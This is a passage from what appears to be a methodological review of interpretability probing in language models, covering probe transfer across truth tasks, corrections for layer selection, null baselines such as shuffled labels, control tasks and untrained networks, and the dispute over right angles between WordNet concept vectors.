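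Transfer between question-answering tasks is weaker. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven datasets to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. The probes transferred among general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed between general knowledge, biology and mathematics. Probes trained on six datasets together still did worse on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself.

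Azizian and colleagues describe most pairs of probes as nearly orthogonal, with cosines below 0.5, which is a loose use of the term. Their main model has 3,584 dimensions. If all were equally active, the cosine between unrelated directions would have a standard deviation of 0.017, though uneven activations would make it larger. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found no cosine above 0.31 between correctness directions from three tasks in five models. Even so, a direction from school science questions improved results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 12.9 percentage points in a Gemma model and 4.8 in a Qwen model. In other cases, transferred directions made results worse.

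Ying and colleagues proposed a better measure of similarity between two probes w_A and w_B:

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B),

where Σ is the covariance of the test data. It predicted transfer almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. Some of this success is built in. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples, and one of the probes was trained on the test domain, which it sorts almost perfectly. Any probe whose scores correlate closely with that one's will also sort the examples well.

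Ying and colleagues found better transfer than Azizian and colleagues did. Probes fitted to any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user (AUROC of about 0.55). A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, including sycophancy, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence of a direction for truth in general.

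The two studies agree more than you would expect from their titles. Azizian and colleagues also found that a probe trained on every dataset, including the target, came close to the specialised probes. Adding the specialised probes' weights together worked about as well. A combined probe can therefore succeed by adding up several separate directions, so its success does not show that the model has a single general one. Leaving the target domain out of training is a more direct test, and in both studies probes sometimes fail it.

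A failed transfer does not prove that no shared direction exists, since the probe may have learned an easier cue instead. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself. Bhandari and colleagues tried to remove the easier cues by appending "True" or "False" to each answer and training the probe to predict whether the added word was right. Features such as an answer's length could not predict the label, because correct and incorrect answers appeared equally often with each word.

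In Gemma-2-2b, the new probe scored 0.76 on held-out questions from the original dataset, and a conventional one scored 0.77. On two datasets that neither probe was trained on, the new probe scored 0.74 and 0.65, and the conventional one scored 0.65 and 0.54. Across three models, the new probes transferred better in five of six cases, although the conventional ones scored higher on the original dataset in two of the three models. The two kinds of probe also used different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

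### Correcting for selection without splitting

Splitting leaves fewer examples for each step. Statisticians have developed two alternatives that use every example for both selection and testing.

*Selective inference* calculates the test result given that the selection happened. Suppose the best of 32 independent layers classifies 63 of 100 examples correctly and the runner-up classifies 60. A layer that carries no information has a 0.6% chance of scoring 63 or more. But the researcher would have reported this layer only if it scored at least 60, and an uninformative layer has a 2.8% chance of doing that. The corrected p-value is therefore 0.006/0.028, or about 0.21. The layers of a real network are correlated, so the calculation needs the joint distribution of their scores. It also needs an exact selection rule, and "we kept the concepts that looked interesting" is too vague to use.

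*Data thinning*, a form of *data fission*, splits each measurement instead of the set of examples. If activations h follow a normal distribution with known covariance Σ, the researcher draws random noise z with mean zero and the same covariance, and forms

h₁ = h + z and h₂ = h − z.

The covariance between the two parts is Σ − Σ = 0, which for normal distributions means they are independent. Both have the same mean as h, so the researcher can find a direction in h₁ and test it in h₂. However, each part has twice the original variance.

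Activations fit these assumptions poorly. A few coordinates can be extremely large, and 200 sentences are too few to determine the covariance of 4,096 coordinates. If the noise has 80% of the right covariance, the two parts still have a correlation of 0.11. Choosing among 32 layers would require the joint covariance of 131,072 coordinates. Neither method seems to be established for concept directions, and the truth-probe studies above use separate examples or datasets instead.

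Even if the covariance were known exactly, thinning could correct only for chance, because both parts of a thinned activation come from the same sentence. They therefore share its template, its author and any property that accompanies the concept.

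## Null baselines from random labels, control concepts and untrained networks

An accuracy of 80% on held-out sentences is hard to interpret without knowing what the same procedure would score if the network did not represent the concept. To get that figure, called a null baseline, the researcher disrupts one part of the study, for example by shuffling the labels or resetting the network's weights, and reruns the rest. A result can easily beat one baseline and fail to beat another, because each disrupts a different part.

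| Null | What it randomises | What it keeps | What beating it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Which example has which label | Activations, number of examples per label | The labels have some relation to the activations |
| One random label per word | The label of each distinct word | Word identity, label frequencies | The probe does more than memorise words |
| Random concepts | The examples that define the concept | Network, method, output of interest | The chosen examples matter more than arbitrary ones |
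| Untrained networks | The learned weights | Architecture, inputs, real labels | Training produced what the probe reads |
| Labels shuffled within groups | Which members of a group have the label | How common the label is in each group | The probe does more than identify the group |

### Shuffled labels and the best of many layers

A permutation test keeps the activations and deals the labels out again at random. If the labels have nothing to do with the activations, the real labelling is just one more random deal, and its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. With B shuffles, the p-value is

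p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (1 + B).

The added 1 counts the real labelling along with the shuffled ones, so p can never be zero. The smallest possible p is 0.05 with 19 shuffles and 0.001 with 999.

In the earlier example of a network with 32 independent layers, the best layer classifies 63 of 100 test examples correctly. If the researcher shuffles the labels 999 times and tests that layer alone, about 6 shuffles will score 63 or more by chance, and p is about 0.007. But the researcher picked the layer for its high score, so each shuffle has to repeat that choice by fitting a probe at all 32 layers and recording the highest score. About 176 of the 999 shuffles will then reach 63, and p is about 0.18.

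If the scores of every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.8, p would be about 0.04. Unlike selective inference, shuffling does not require the researcher to know the correlation, because each shuffle uses the same new labels at every layer and so preserves it.

Comparing a probe's best layer with a null averaged over all layers is an easy mistake. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes for the correctness of medical answers in four models and four styles of writing. With shuffled labels, AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, close to chance, but the best-layer values averaged 0.557 and reached 0.622. The real labels gave 0.71 to 0.77, so the finding holds, but a best-layer AUROC of 0.60 could have come from shuffled labels.

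The same method works for a search through features. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) looked for the feature whose average activation differed most between two groups of prompts. The largest difference was 31.55. In 200 shuffles, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55, so p is 1/201. The paper mainly discusses a different feature, whose difference of 11.87 is also well above the 95% interval for the shuffled maximum (0.60 to 3.34).

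Refitting every probe for every shuffle can take a lot of compute. With 1,000 shuffles, 25 sets of activations and five folds, a researcher must fit 125,000 probes. *Excess Separability* (2026), which tests whether a model has already seen a benchmark's questions, avoids this refitting by using ridge regression. A ridge probe's predictions, unlike a logistic probe's, are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels, so new labels require only a new multiplication, and the whole test takes seconds on a laptop.

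Researchers should also refit the direction after each shuffle. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) sorted 75 social roles into five levels, from micro to macro, and computed a direction from the 30 roles nearest each end. When the researchers kept this direction fixed and shuffled only the roles' labels, they found strong evidence that the levels fell in order along it. The evidence was weaker when they recomputed the direction after every shuffle. The weaker result is fairer because a direction fitted to arbitrary groups of roles would also tend to separate those groups. The paper therefore describes the stronger result as conditional on the observed direction.

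### A random label for every word

If the same words appear in training and test sentences, a probe can beat a shuffled-label baseline just by memorising that "dog" is usually a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a baseline for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every distinct word a random part of speech and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be a verb in every sentence. A probe can learn such labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

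Hewitt and Liang called this a control task and defined selectivity as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the control labels. They studied ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, and tested whether probes could identify each word's part of speech and the word it depends on grammatically. For the dependency control task, they randomly gave each distinct word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

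| Task and probe | Real labels (%) | Control labels (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer with 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Grammatical links, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical links, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
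| Grammatical links, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The probes with hidden layers are small neural networks, and the bilinear probe is the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words. On parts of speech, the larger probes were barely more accurate than the linear one, but they learned the random labels far better. Even the linear probe reached 71.2% accuracy on the random labels. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit what a probe can learn, did not reliably raise selectivity.

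A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, so a probe there may depend less on any representation of grammar.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that control tasks do not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same label. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the label a word had in training and guesses the most common label for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that memorise badly. They saw no reason to penalise memorising, since people also have to memorise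 words to learn a language.

This is a good argument against using selectivity to choose a probe. It is a weaker argument against using the control task as a baseline, because a researcher who suspects memorising wants to know how accurate a probe can be by memorising alone.

Pimentel and colleagues proposed control functions as a replacement. Instead of changing the labels, a control function removes information from the activations. They replaced each word's activation, which depends on the whole sentence, with a vector that depends only on the word. They then measured how much more the activation reveals about the true label T:

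gain = H(T | word vector) − H(T | activation).

H is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, that remains once the vector is known. For English parts of speech, 0.39 bits remained with a standard set of word vectors (fastText) and 0.23 with activations from multilingual BERT, a gain of 0.16. The gain from BERT was positive in only five of eleven languages. In theory the gain cannot be negative, since the activation also identifies the word, so the negative values reflect the limits of estimating it with trained probes.

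Control accuracy also depends on more than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) assigns random parts of speech to words and compares a trained GPT-2 with a copy whose weights were reset at random. It uses three kinds of probe, including a learned prefix that prompts the model itself to name the label.

| Probe | Control labels, trained GPT-2 (%) | Control labels, random GPT-2 (%) | Real labels, random GPT-2 (%) |
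|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 74.48 | 7.66 | 13.14 |
| One with hidden layers | 69.58 | 45.71 | 47.89 |
| Logistic | 48.75 | 35.76 | 38.84 |

Resetting the network lowered every control accuracy figure, and for prompting it fell almost to the 6.58% that comes from always guessing the most common label. Control accuracy therefore measures more than the probe's ability to memorise. The two nulls also favour different probes. Prompting had the lowest selectivity of the three on the trained network (19.80, against 24.43 and 40.81), which suggests that it learns the most by itself, but it learned almost nothing about real parts of speech on the random network, which suggests the opposite.

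### Random concepts in TCAV

Researchers who study image classifiers met the same problem in a different form. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method called TCAV to measure whether a concept such as "striped" matters to an output such as "zebra". They trained a linear classifier to separate pictures of striped things from random pictures and took its weights as a direction v. For each zebra picture, they calculated how fast the zebra score h would change if the activation moved slightly along v:

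S = ∇h · v.

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. A score of 1 means moving towards "striped" makes "zebra" more likely in every one of these pictures, and 0.5 is neutral.

Kim and colleagues noted that a random collection of pictures also yields a direction. To guard against this, they repeated the training many times, typically 500, with new random pictures as the negative examples each time, and used a t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5.

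This procedure varies only the negative examples. All 500 directions use the same concept pictures, so they may be similar even if those pictures have nothing in common. Repetition also makes trivial differences statistically significant. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs is 4.5 standard errors from the neutral value of 0.5.

In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) tried the test on pairs that should be unrelated, such as textures and great white sharks, or colours and aprons. The result was significant every time. They replaced the t-test with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels of the concept pictures and computes a new direction from each shuffle. They also replaced S with the change in the output after a larger step along v. With both changes, the false positive rate was 13% for textures and 5% for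 colours, and 0% for both after correcting for the number of tests.

Most of the improvement for textures came from the permutation test. The false positive rate was still 93% with the new score and the old t-test, but 60% with the old score and the permutation test. These percentages are consistent with only 15 tests (three textures at five layers), so they are imprecise. Also, no one knows for certain that the network ignores texture when it classifies sharks.

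Pfau and colleagues explain that scores from shuffled labels do not follow a bell curve and that the t-test underestimates how much they vary. Near the output, the network is almost linear, so a step in a given direction raises the shark score for nearly all pictures or for hardly any. Meaningless directions therefore tend to score close to 0 or 1, though their scores average about 0.5.

Later work has changed both the test and the score. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) compares the concept's scores with scores from directions that separate one random set of pictures from another. It still uses a t-test, but random concepts are now an explicit baseline. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) traces the remaining instability to counting the signs of S. If a concept has no influence, S is close to zero, and a tiny change in v can flip its sign. More pictures make v more precise but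 don't settle the sign. α-TCAV therefore counts an S near zero as about one half, instead of zero or one.

### Untrained networks

A network with random weights is the natural null for the claim that a network learned something. The best-known paper advocating this baseline in AI interpretability takes its title from an fMRI study of a dead salmon. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put the salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis identified some voxels as responding, and they used this result to argue for correcting for multiple comparisons. A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so at a threshold of p < 0.001, about 130 would pass by chance.

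In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) gave the language model BERT random weights, passed 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main axes of variation in these averages correlated with the reviews' sentiment, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance in cross-validation.

The comparison with the salmon is imperfect because the salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, so correcting for multiple tests removes the finding. A BERT with random weights still receives the reviews and gives each word its own vector. The average activation therefore depends on which words a review contains, and some of those words reveal its sentiment. The probe's accuracy is real and would survive a correction for multiple tests, but it is not evidence that BERT learned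 anything about sentiment. Méloux and colleagues also consider the problem deeper than the salmon's. They argue that the data often cannot determine which of several explanations of a network is right.

They propose the following test as a minimum:

1. Choose a measure of success, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out sentences.
2. Apply the interpretability method to the trained network and record the result.
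3. Create a set of null networks, for example by giving the same architecture new random weights.
4. Apply the whole method again to each null network.
5. Calculate the p-value with the permutation formula, using null networks in place of shuffles.

Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three probing tasks, using 20 random networks for each. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers passed, and their advantage over the random networks was much smaller than their advantage over guessing the most common label. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small model, pythia-160m. Probes on its final layers clearly beat those on the random networks.

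With 20 random networks in the sentiment experiment, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer can pass at the 5% level only by beating all of them. If one random network does as well, p rises to 0.095. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would require at least 239 random networks for 12 layers. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers. The experiment shows that doing better than guessing is poor evidence of learned sentiment, but it does not show that BERT learned none.

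Some "untrained" baselines keep trained word embeddings. For the place names, Méloux and colleagues randomised only the layers above the embeddings, so the null already contained whatever the embeddings encode about geography. Hewitt and Liang had earlier run ELMo's trained word vectors through an untrained recurrent network. A linear probe on the output was 96.3% accurate for parts of speech, almost as accurate as a probe on the trained layers.

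Control-task results on untrained networks appear to conflict. From Hewitt and Liang's figures, a linear probe learned random word labels more accurately on the untrained ELMo layers (75.7%) than on the first trained layer (71.2%). In the GPT-2 experiment, random weights made the control task harder. This may be because the untrained version of ELMo kept its trained word vectors, which make words easy to tell apart, while the GPT-2 experiment reset the parameters at random.

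Some null networks are useless for some methods. Méloux and colleagues list random rotation of the activations as an option, which scrambles the individual neurons and so makes a sensible null for claims about single neurons. But an ordinary linear probe trained on the rotated activations will end up with weights rotated to match and score exactly the same. Every null result will then equal the real one, and p will be 1 whatever the network has learned.

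### Choosing what a null must keep

A null baseline should randomise the relationship the researcher claims to have found and preserve as many other explanations for the result as possible. Suppose 80 of 100 comedy reviews and 20 of 100 horror reviews are positive. A sentiment probe that detects only genre will score 80%. Shuffling all the labels gives a null of about 50%, so the probe seems to have found sentiment. Shuffling labels only within each genre preserves the number of positive reviews in each, so detecting genre still gives a score of about 80% on the shuffled labels, and the probe no longer beats the null.

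If every comedy review is positive and every horror review is negative, genre and sentiment are perfectly aliased. Shuffling the sentiment labels within each genre then changes nothing, so the null correctly equals the real result.

A null must also preserve the dependence between examples. Suppose again that a test set of 200 sentences contains only ten adjectives, and that a probe gets every sentence right for seven adjectives and wrong for the other three. If a researcher shuffles each sentence's label separately, the probe's 70% accuracy is 5.7 standard deviations above chance. But someone tossing a coin for each adjective would get at least seven of the ten right 17% of the time. The researcher should shuffle labels between adjectives, so that all 20 sentences with the same adjective get the same label.

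*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applies this idea to attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. It identified the heads most important for sycophancy and for lying. In one Gemma model with 208 heads, the top 15 for each had 13 in common, while two random sets of 15 would share about one. Important heads might cluster in the same layers for any task, so the researchers shuffled heads only within each layer. The overlap remained significant in all eight models they tested this way.

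Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, designed their null around a particular shortcut. They used chain-of-thought prompting to make a model write out its reasoning before answering, then inserted the activation from each reasoning token into a run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled an activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" otherwise. Linear probes predicted these labels on new questions with an average AUROC of 0.84 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.80 in Qwen 2.5 7B across 25 tasks.

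Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only an activation's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the success rate at every position. Probes trained on the shuffled labels had an average AUROC of 0.55 in LLaMA and 0.53 in Qwen. Subtracting these averages from those of probes trained on the real labels gives mean selectivities of 0.284 and 0.263, so position explains little of the probes' success. Selectivity was positive in all 50 combinations of model and task, though only 0.042 for Qwen on questions about causes.

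They also ran a closer analogue of Hewitt and Liang's control task, giving each position a single random label. Probes learned these labels somewhat better, which reduced the mean selectivities to 0.221 and 0.197. The within-position shuffle is more relevant to the suspected shortcut because it keeps each position's actual success rate.

However, shuffling within positions does not preserve each question's success rate, and some questions have many more recovering activations than others. A probe that detected only whether a question was easy could therefore still beat this null. Shuffling labels among the activations of a single question would test for that.

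In the eLife article *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Rubinov discusses how much a null should preserve. Rubinov distinguishes circular analysis of noise, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues described, from circular analysis of knowledge. The second kind produces a finding that is real and would replicate, but that restates something already known. The finding looks like a discovery because the researcher tested it against a null that leaves out the known fact.

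Rubinov's example is "cosmicity", an invented measure of how much a system resembles the universe. The human brain has billions of interacting neurons spread through space, as the universe has galaxies, so a brain would score far higher than a randomly wired network. A significant result would add nothing to what anatomists already know about the brain's wiring. Rubinov estimates that this problem affected more than 3,000 studies of brain networks in a decade.

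The remedy is a benchmark model, which generates data that match all the important known facts but are otherwise as random as possible. A new finding has to exceed what the benchmark produces. Building one can be difficult, and Rubinov acknowledges that neuroscience has no such model even for vision.

Shuffled labels are often a weak null for concept directions, of the kind Rubinov criticises. We already know that a language model's activations carry information about the words in its input, and that words carry information about sentiment, so beating shuffled labels adds little. Stronger benchmarks include an untrained network and a classifier that uses only the wording, like the one Garg fitted to conversations with Llama-2-Chat. The dispute over WordNet categories depends largely on whether shuffled unembeddings and nonsense categories keep enough of the real data's structure to be fair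 nulls.

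## A disputed case: the geometry of hierarchical concepts

WordNet sorts English words into a hierarchy of categories, so that "dog" falls under "mammal" and "mammal" under "animal". In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) used WordNet to argue that language models represent such hierarchies through right angles. After an early version won an award at a 2024 workshop, critics produced the same pictures from lists of unrelated words. Park and colleagues then added baselines, and the critics repeated their objection in 2025.

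### Why a hierarchy should produce right angles

The argument starts from what a vector for "animal" should do. Adding it to the model's final activation should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between one animal word and another. By the formula for next-token probabilities, adding a vector ℓ changes the log-odds of word y₁ against word y₀ by

ℓᵀ(g(y₁) − g(y₀)),

where g(y) is the word's unembedding vector in suitable coordinates. To keep the odds between "dog" and "eagle" fixed, both words need the same inner product with ℓ(animal), and so does every other animal word. By the same reasoning, all non-animal words share a second value, which becomes 0 with the right choice of origin.

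The difference ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal) favours mammals over other animals. Adding ℓ(animal) must leave that choice alone, so the two vectors have to be orthogonal:

ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)) = 0.

Park and colleagues prove this for any concepts whose vectors behave as required. They also prove related statements, such as that ℓ(animal) is orthogonal to ℓ(bird) − ℓ(mammal). Whether a real model has such vectors is an empirical question.

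A model's outputs do not determine the angles between its unembedding vectors, so the prediction means nothing until someone chooses the coordinates. Park and colleagues choose them by whitening:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]).

The transformation centres the unembedding vectors by subtracting their average, E[γ], then whitens them by stretching and squeezing the space until the vocabulary has variance 1 in every direction and no correlations between coordinates. With centring alone, the right angles disappeared.

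### The WordNet experiment

WordNet's units are synsets, groups of words that share a meaning. For each synset, Park and colleagues collected its own words and those of all its descendants, then added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. Gemma-2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and represents each one in 2,048 dimensions. They kept the synsets with at least 50 words in that vocabulary, which left 593 noun and 364 verb concepts. This rule does not depend on any result, so it does not bias the study's findings.

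To estimate a concept's vector, write μ for the average whitened vector of its words and Σ for their covariance, which has to be regularised because there are far fewer words than dimensions. The direction u is Σ⁻¹μ scaled to length one, and the concept's vector is

ℓ = (u·μ)u.

This is a form of discriminant analysis. It favours directions along which the concept's words lie far from the centre of the vocabulary and close together. If the words scatter equally in all directions, ℓ is their average, μ.

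For the noun concepts, the cosine between the parent's vector and the child-minus-parent difference was close to 0, as predicted. The verbs gave similar results, and so did the nouns in LLaMA-3-8B.

The paper's best-known pictures use hand-picked categories instead of WordNet's. WordNet divides animals into groups such as "chordate" and "aquatic vertebrate", so Park and colleagues had ChatGPT generate word lists for familiar groups such as mammals, birds and fish, and checked the lists by hand. They projected the vocabulary onto planes and three-dimensional spaces spanned by the concept vectors. The animal words formed tidy clusters, with the categories at the corners of a simplex.

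### The same pictures from nonsense

The critics reran the code on two new sets of word lists and described the results in a post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. One set grouped words by emotion, and the other had five categories of about a hundred unrelated words each. The nonsense categories also formed a simplex and showed right angles. "Joy" and "sadness" were at right angles too, although the critics expected them to point in opposite directions. In a later version, they replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with a random one and found the same geometry.

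Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, blame the combination of whitening and high dimension, which they say makes "almost everything almost orthogonal". This is true in a precise sense. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) notes that whitening vectors with their own covariance guarantees that they have a mean of zero, an identity covariance matrix and an average squared length of d, the number of dimensions. The squared inner product of two tokens, averaged over all pairs, is therefore also d. If all of Gemma's tokens were equally long, their typical cosine would be 1/√2048, or 0.022, the same as for random directions.

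But that average covers about 33 billion pairs. A category of 100 words accounts for 4,950 of them, which could all have a cosine of 0.5 with almost no effect on the average. Whitening makes unrelated words nearly orthogonal, but related words can still cluster. It may even make clusters easier to find. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on unwhitened unembeddings did not learn meaningful features.

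High dimension alone also cannot explain the main result. Suppose the parent's vector p and the child's vector c are orthogonal and equally long. Then p·(c − p) = −|p|², the difference c − p has length √2|p|, and the cosine between p and c − p is −1/√2, or about −0.71. The test would therefore fail badly if almost all concept vectors were orthogonal, so something else must allow arbitrary categories to pass it.

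### Park's reply and the new baselines

In the comments under the post, Park agreed that the original experiments "lacked sufficient baselines" and pointed to a new version of the paper that included them. Park also disputed the emotion result. The critics had drawn their plot without estimating a vector for joy. When Park estimated one from the critics' word lists, its cosine with sadness was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and the sadness-minus-joy difference was 0.68, so neither pair was close to a right angle.

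The theory predicts this positive cosine, since the vectors for two kinds of emotion should share an "emotion" component. The critics worried that such vectors would make it impossible to steer a model from one emotion towards its opposite. But in Park's framework, a researcher would steer with the difference between the two vectors, and moving along joy minus sadness reduces the component along sadness.

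The new baselines for the right angles changed either the parent or the token vectors. In the shuffled versions, Park and colleagues randomly assigned the unembedding vectors to words, so "mammal" became an arbitrary collection of vectors but remained a subset of "animal".

| Token vectors | Parent | Words used to estimate each concept | Cosine of parent with child minus parent |
|---|---|---|---|
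| Real | True | All | Near 0 |
| Real | Random concept | All | Far from 0 |
| Shuffled | True | All | Near 0 |
| Real | True | Independent 70% samples | Near 0 |
| Shuffled | True | Independent 70% samples | About −0.2 |

Park and colleagues take the random-parent result as a sign that the right angles are not merely a byproduct of high dimension. They are correct, but the baseline is easy to beat. A random parent usually shares neither words nor meaning with the child, so the cosine should be near −0.71. The comparison therefore cannot show whether true parents do better because of shared meaning or shared words.

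The shuffled vectors distinguish between the two explanations. When all words were included, meaningless concepts produced right angles as reliably as real ones. The critics found the same with nonsense categories and random unembeddings. Park and colleagues explained that this happens because each child's word list is contained in its parent's.

### Right angles from set inclusion

The reason is easiest to see if every token vector has length one and is orthogonal to all the others. Let S be the parent's set of words and T the child's, and let each concept's vector be the average of its members. Two different tokens have an inner product of 0, so only shared words contribute:

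ℓ(S)·ℓ(T) = |S ∩ T| / (|S| |T|).

If T lies inside S, the overlap is T itself, and the inner product is |T|/(|S||T|) = 1/|S|. The squared length of ℓ(S) is also 1/|S|. Therefore

ℓ(S)·(ℓ(T) − ℓ(S)) = 1/|S| − 1/|S| = 0.

The words in S and T can be anything. The right angle only reflects the fact that one list contains the other, which the researcher knew before looking at the network.

The critics made the same argument with invented categories, but one example contains a slip. In it, the tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", and a alone is a "lant". The critics represent a category by the sum of its tokens, which gives (a + b + c)·(a − (a + b + c)) = 1 − 3 = −2. Using the average instead gives 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. Their other examples, such as the right angle between a parent and the difference between two of its children, also hold with sums.

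An appendix by Park and colleagues derives the same result for averages of random normal vectors, which are nearly orthogonal in high dimension. The critics were therefore right that arbitrary categories pass the test. Whitening and high dimension make the token vectors nearly orthogonal, and the result then follows because one category contains the other.

### What independent samples change

To break the set inclusion, Park and colleagues estimated each concept from its own random 70% of words, so a word in the child's sample might be missing from the parent's. The real vectors still gave cosines near 0, while the shuffled ones gave about −0.2, which Park and colleagues call "highly nontrivial" in a high-dimensional space.

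The same simplified model shows where a figure like −0.2 comes from. Suppose the child has n words and the parent has r times as many. The samples contain 0.7n and 0.7rn words, and they share 0.49n on average, because a shared word has to enter both. So

ℓ(S)·ℓ(T) = 0.49n / (0.7rn × 0.7n) = 1/(rn), and ℓ(S)·ℓ(S) = 1/(0.7rn).

The second number is larger, which makes the inner product of the parent with the difference negative. Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors gives a cosine of

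−0.3 / √(r − 0.4).

This is −0.24 when the parent is twice the size of the child, −0.19 when it is three times the size and −0.10 when it is ten times. The calculation is idealised and does not appear in the paper, which uses discriminant analysis instead of averages. But it suggests that the −0.2 for shuffled vectors is about what sampling should produce when the categories are meaningless.

The real vectors did not show this shift, so something about them is not arbitrary, but it need not be the hierarchy. Suppose the words of a 200-word parent share a component that gives any two of them a cosine of 0.1, and the child is an arbitrary half of the parent. In the same model, independent 70% samples then give a cosine of −0.06 instead of −0.24. The shared component cancels out of the difference between the two samples, and it makes the parent's vector much longer than the noise. On a plot,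 −0.06 would be hard to tell from a right angle.

So an arbitrary half of the animals would seem to pass the test almost as well as the mammals. The shuffled baseline doesn't reveal this because it destroys both the parent category and the child. A better null would keep the parent's words and vectors and choose the child's words from them at random. Shuffling labels within genres is a similar control, which tests whether a sentiment probe detects more than genre. Without such a null, the comparison shows that the parent categories are real clusters but gives little evidence about how the model represents the divisions inside them.

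The critics acknowledged in the comments that Park and colleagues had sent them "much better random shuffling controls", but their 2025 version does not appear to address those controls. The abstract of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* calls the results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces", and Golechha and colleagues' ICLR slide says that random data give similar results. Neither mentions the independent samples, for which shuffled data did not give the same result.

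### Words that played no part in the fit

The strongest evidence in the paper comes from a different test. Park and colleagues fitted each concept's vector to 70% of its words, then measured how far the remaining 30% lay along it:

g(y)·ℓ / |ℓ|².

The theory predicts a value of 1 for words that belong to the concept and 0 for words that don't. The fitted words average exactly 1 whatever the concept, because μ·ℓ and |ℓ|² both equal (u·μ)², so their position is not evidence for the theory. The average for unseen words is not fixed in this way. For most noun concepts it was close to 1, while random words averaged close to 0. When the vectors were shuffled, the unseen words were also close to 0, as the simplified model predicts, since a new token is orthogonal to all the tokens in the average.

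This also explains why meaningless categories looked so convincing in the plots. Park and colleagues fitted the vectors to all the words, then plotted those same words on axes defined by the vectors. With this double dipping, a meaningless category produces a cluster in the right place just as a real one does. The simplex adds no evidence either, because a handful of vectors in 2,048 dimensions will almost always form one. Park replied that the theory also predicts that each category's words gather at its corner of the simplex. That would be a real test if the words had not been used to fit the vectors.

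One reader of the critics' post also obtained simplices from tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary, but in the pictures their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. Averaging unrelated tokens should have this effect because most of their components cancel. In 2,048 dimensions, the average of 100 unrelated whitened tokens has a length of about 4.5, compared with about 15 if the tokens had a typical cosine of 0.1 with each other.

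Sibling categories such as "mammal" and "bird" provide further evidence, because they have few words in common and so set inclusion cannot make their vectors similar. Park and colleagues found that siblings had similar vectors, but that the similarity disappeared when they shuffled the tokens. The similarity between parent and child categories remained after shuffling, as expected if it comes from shared words.

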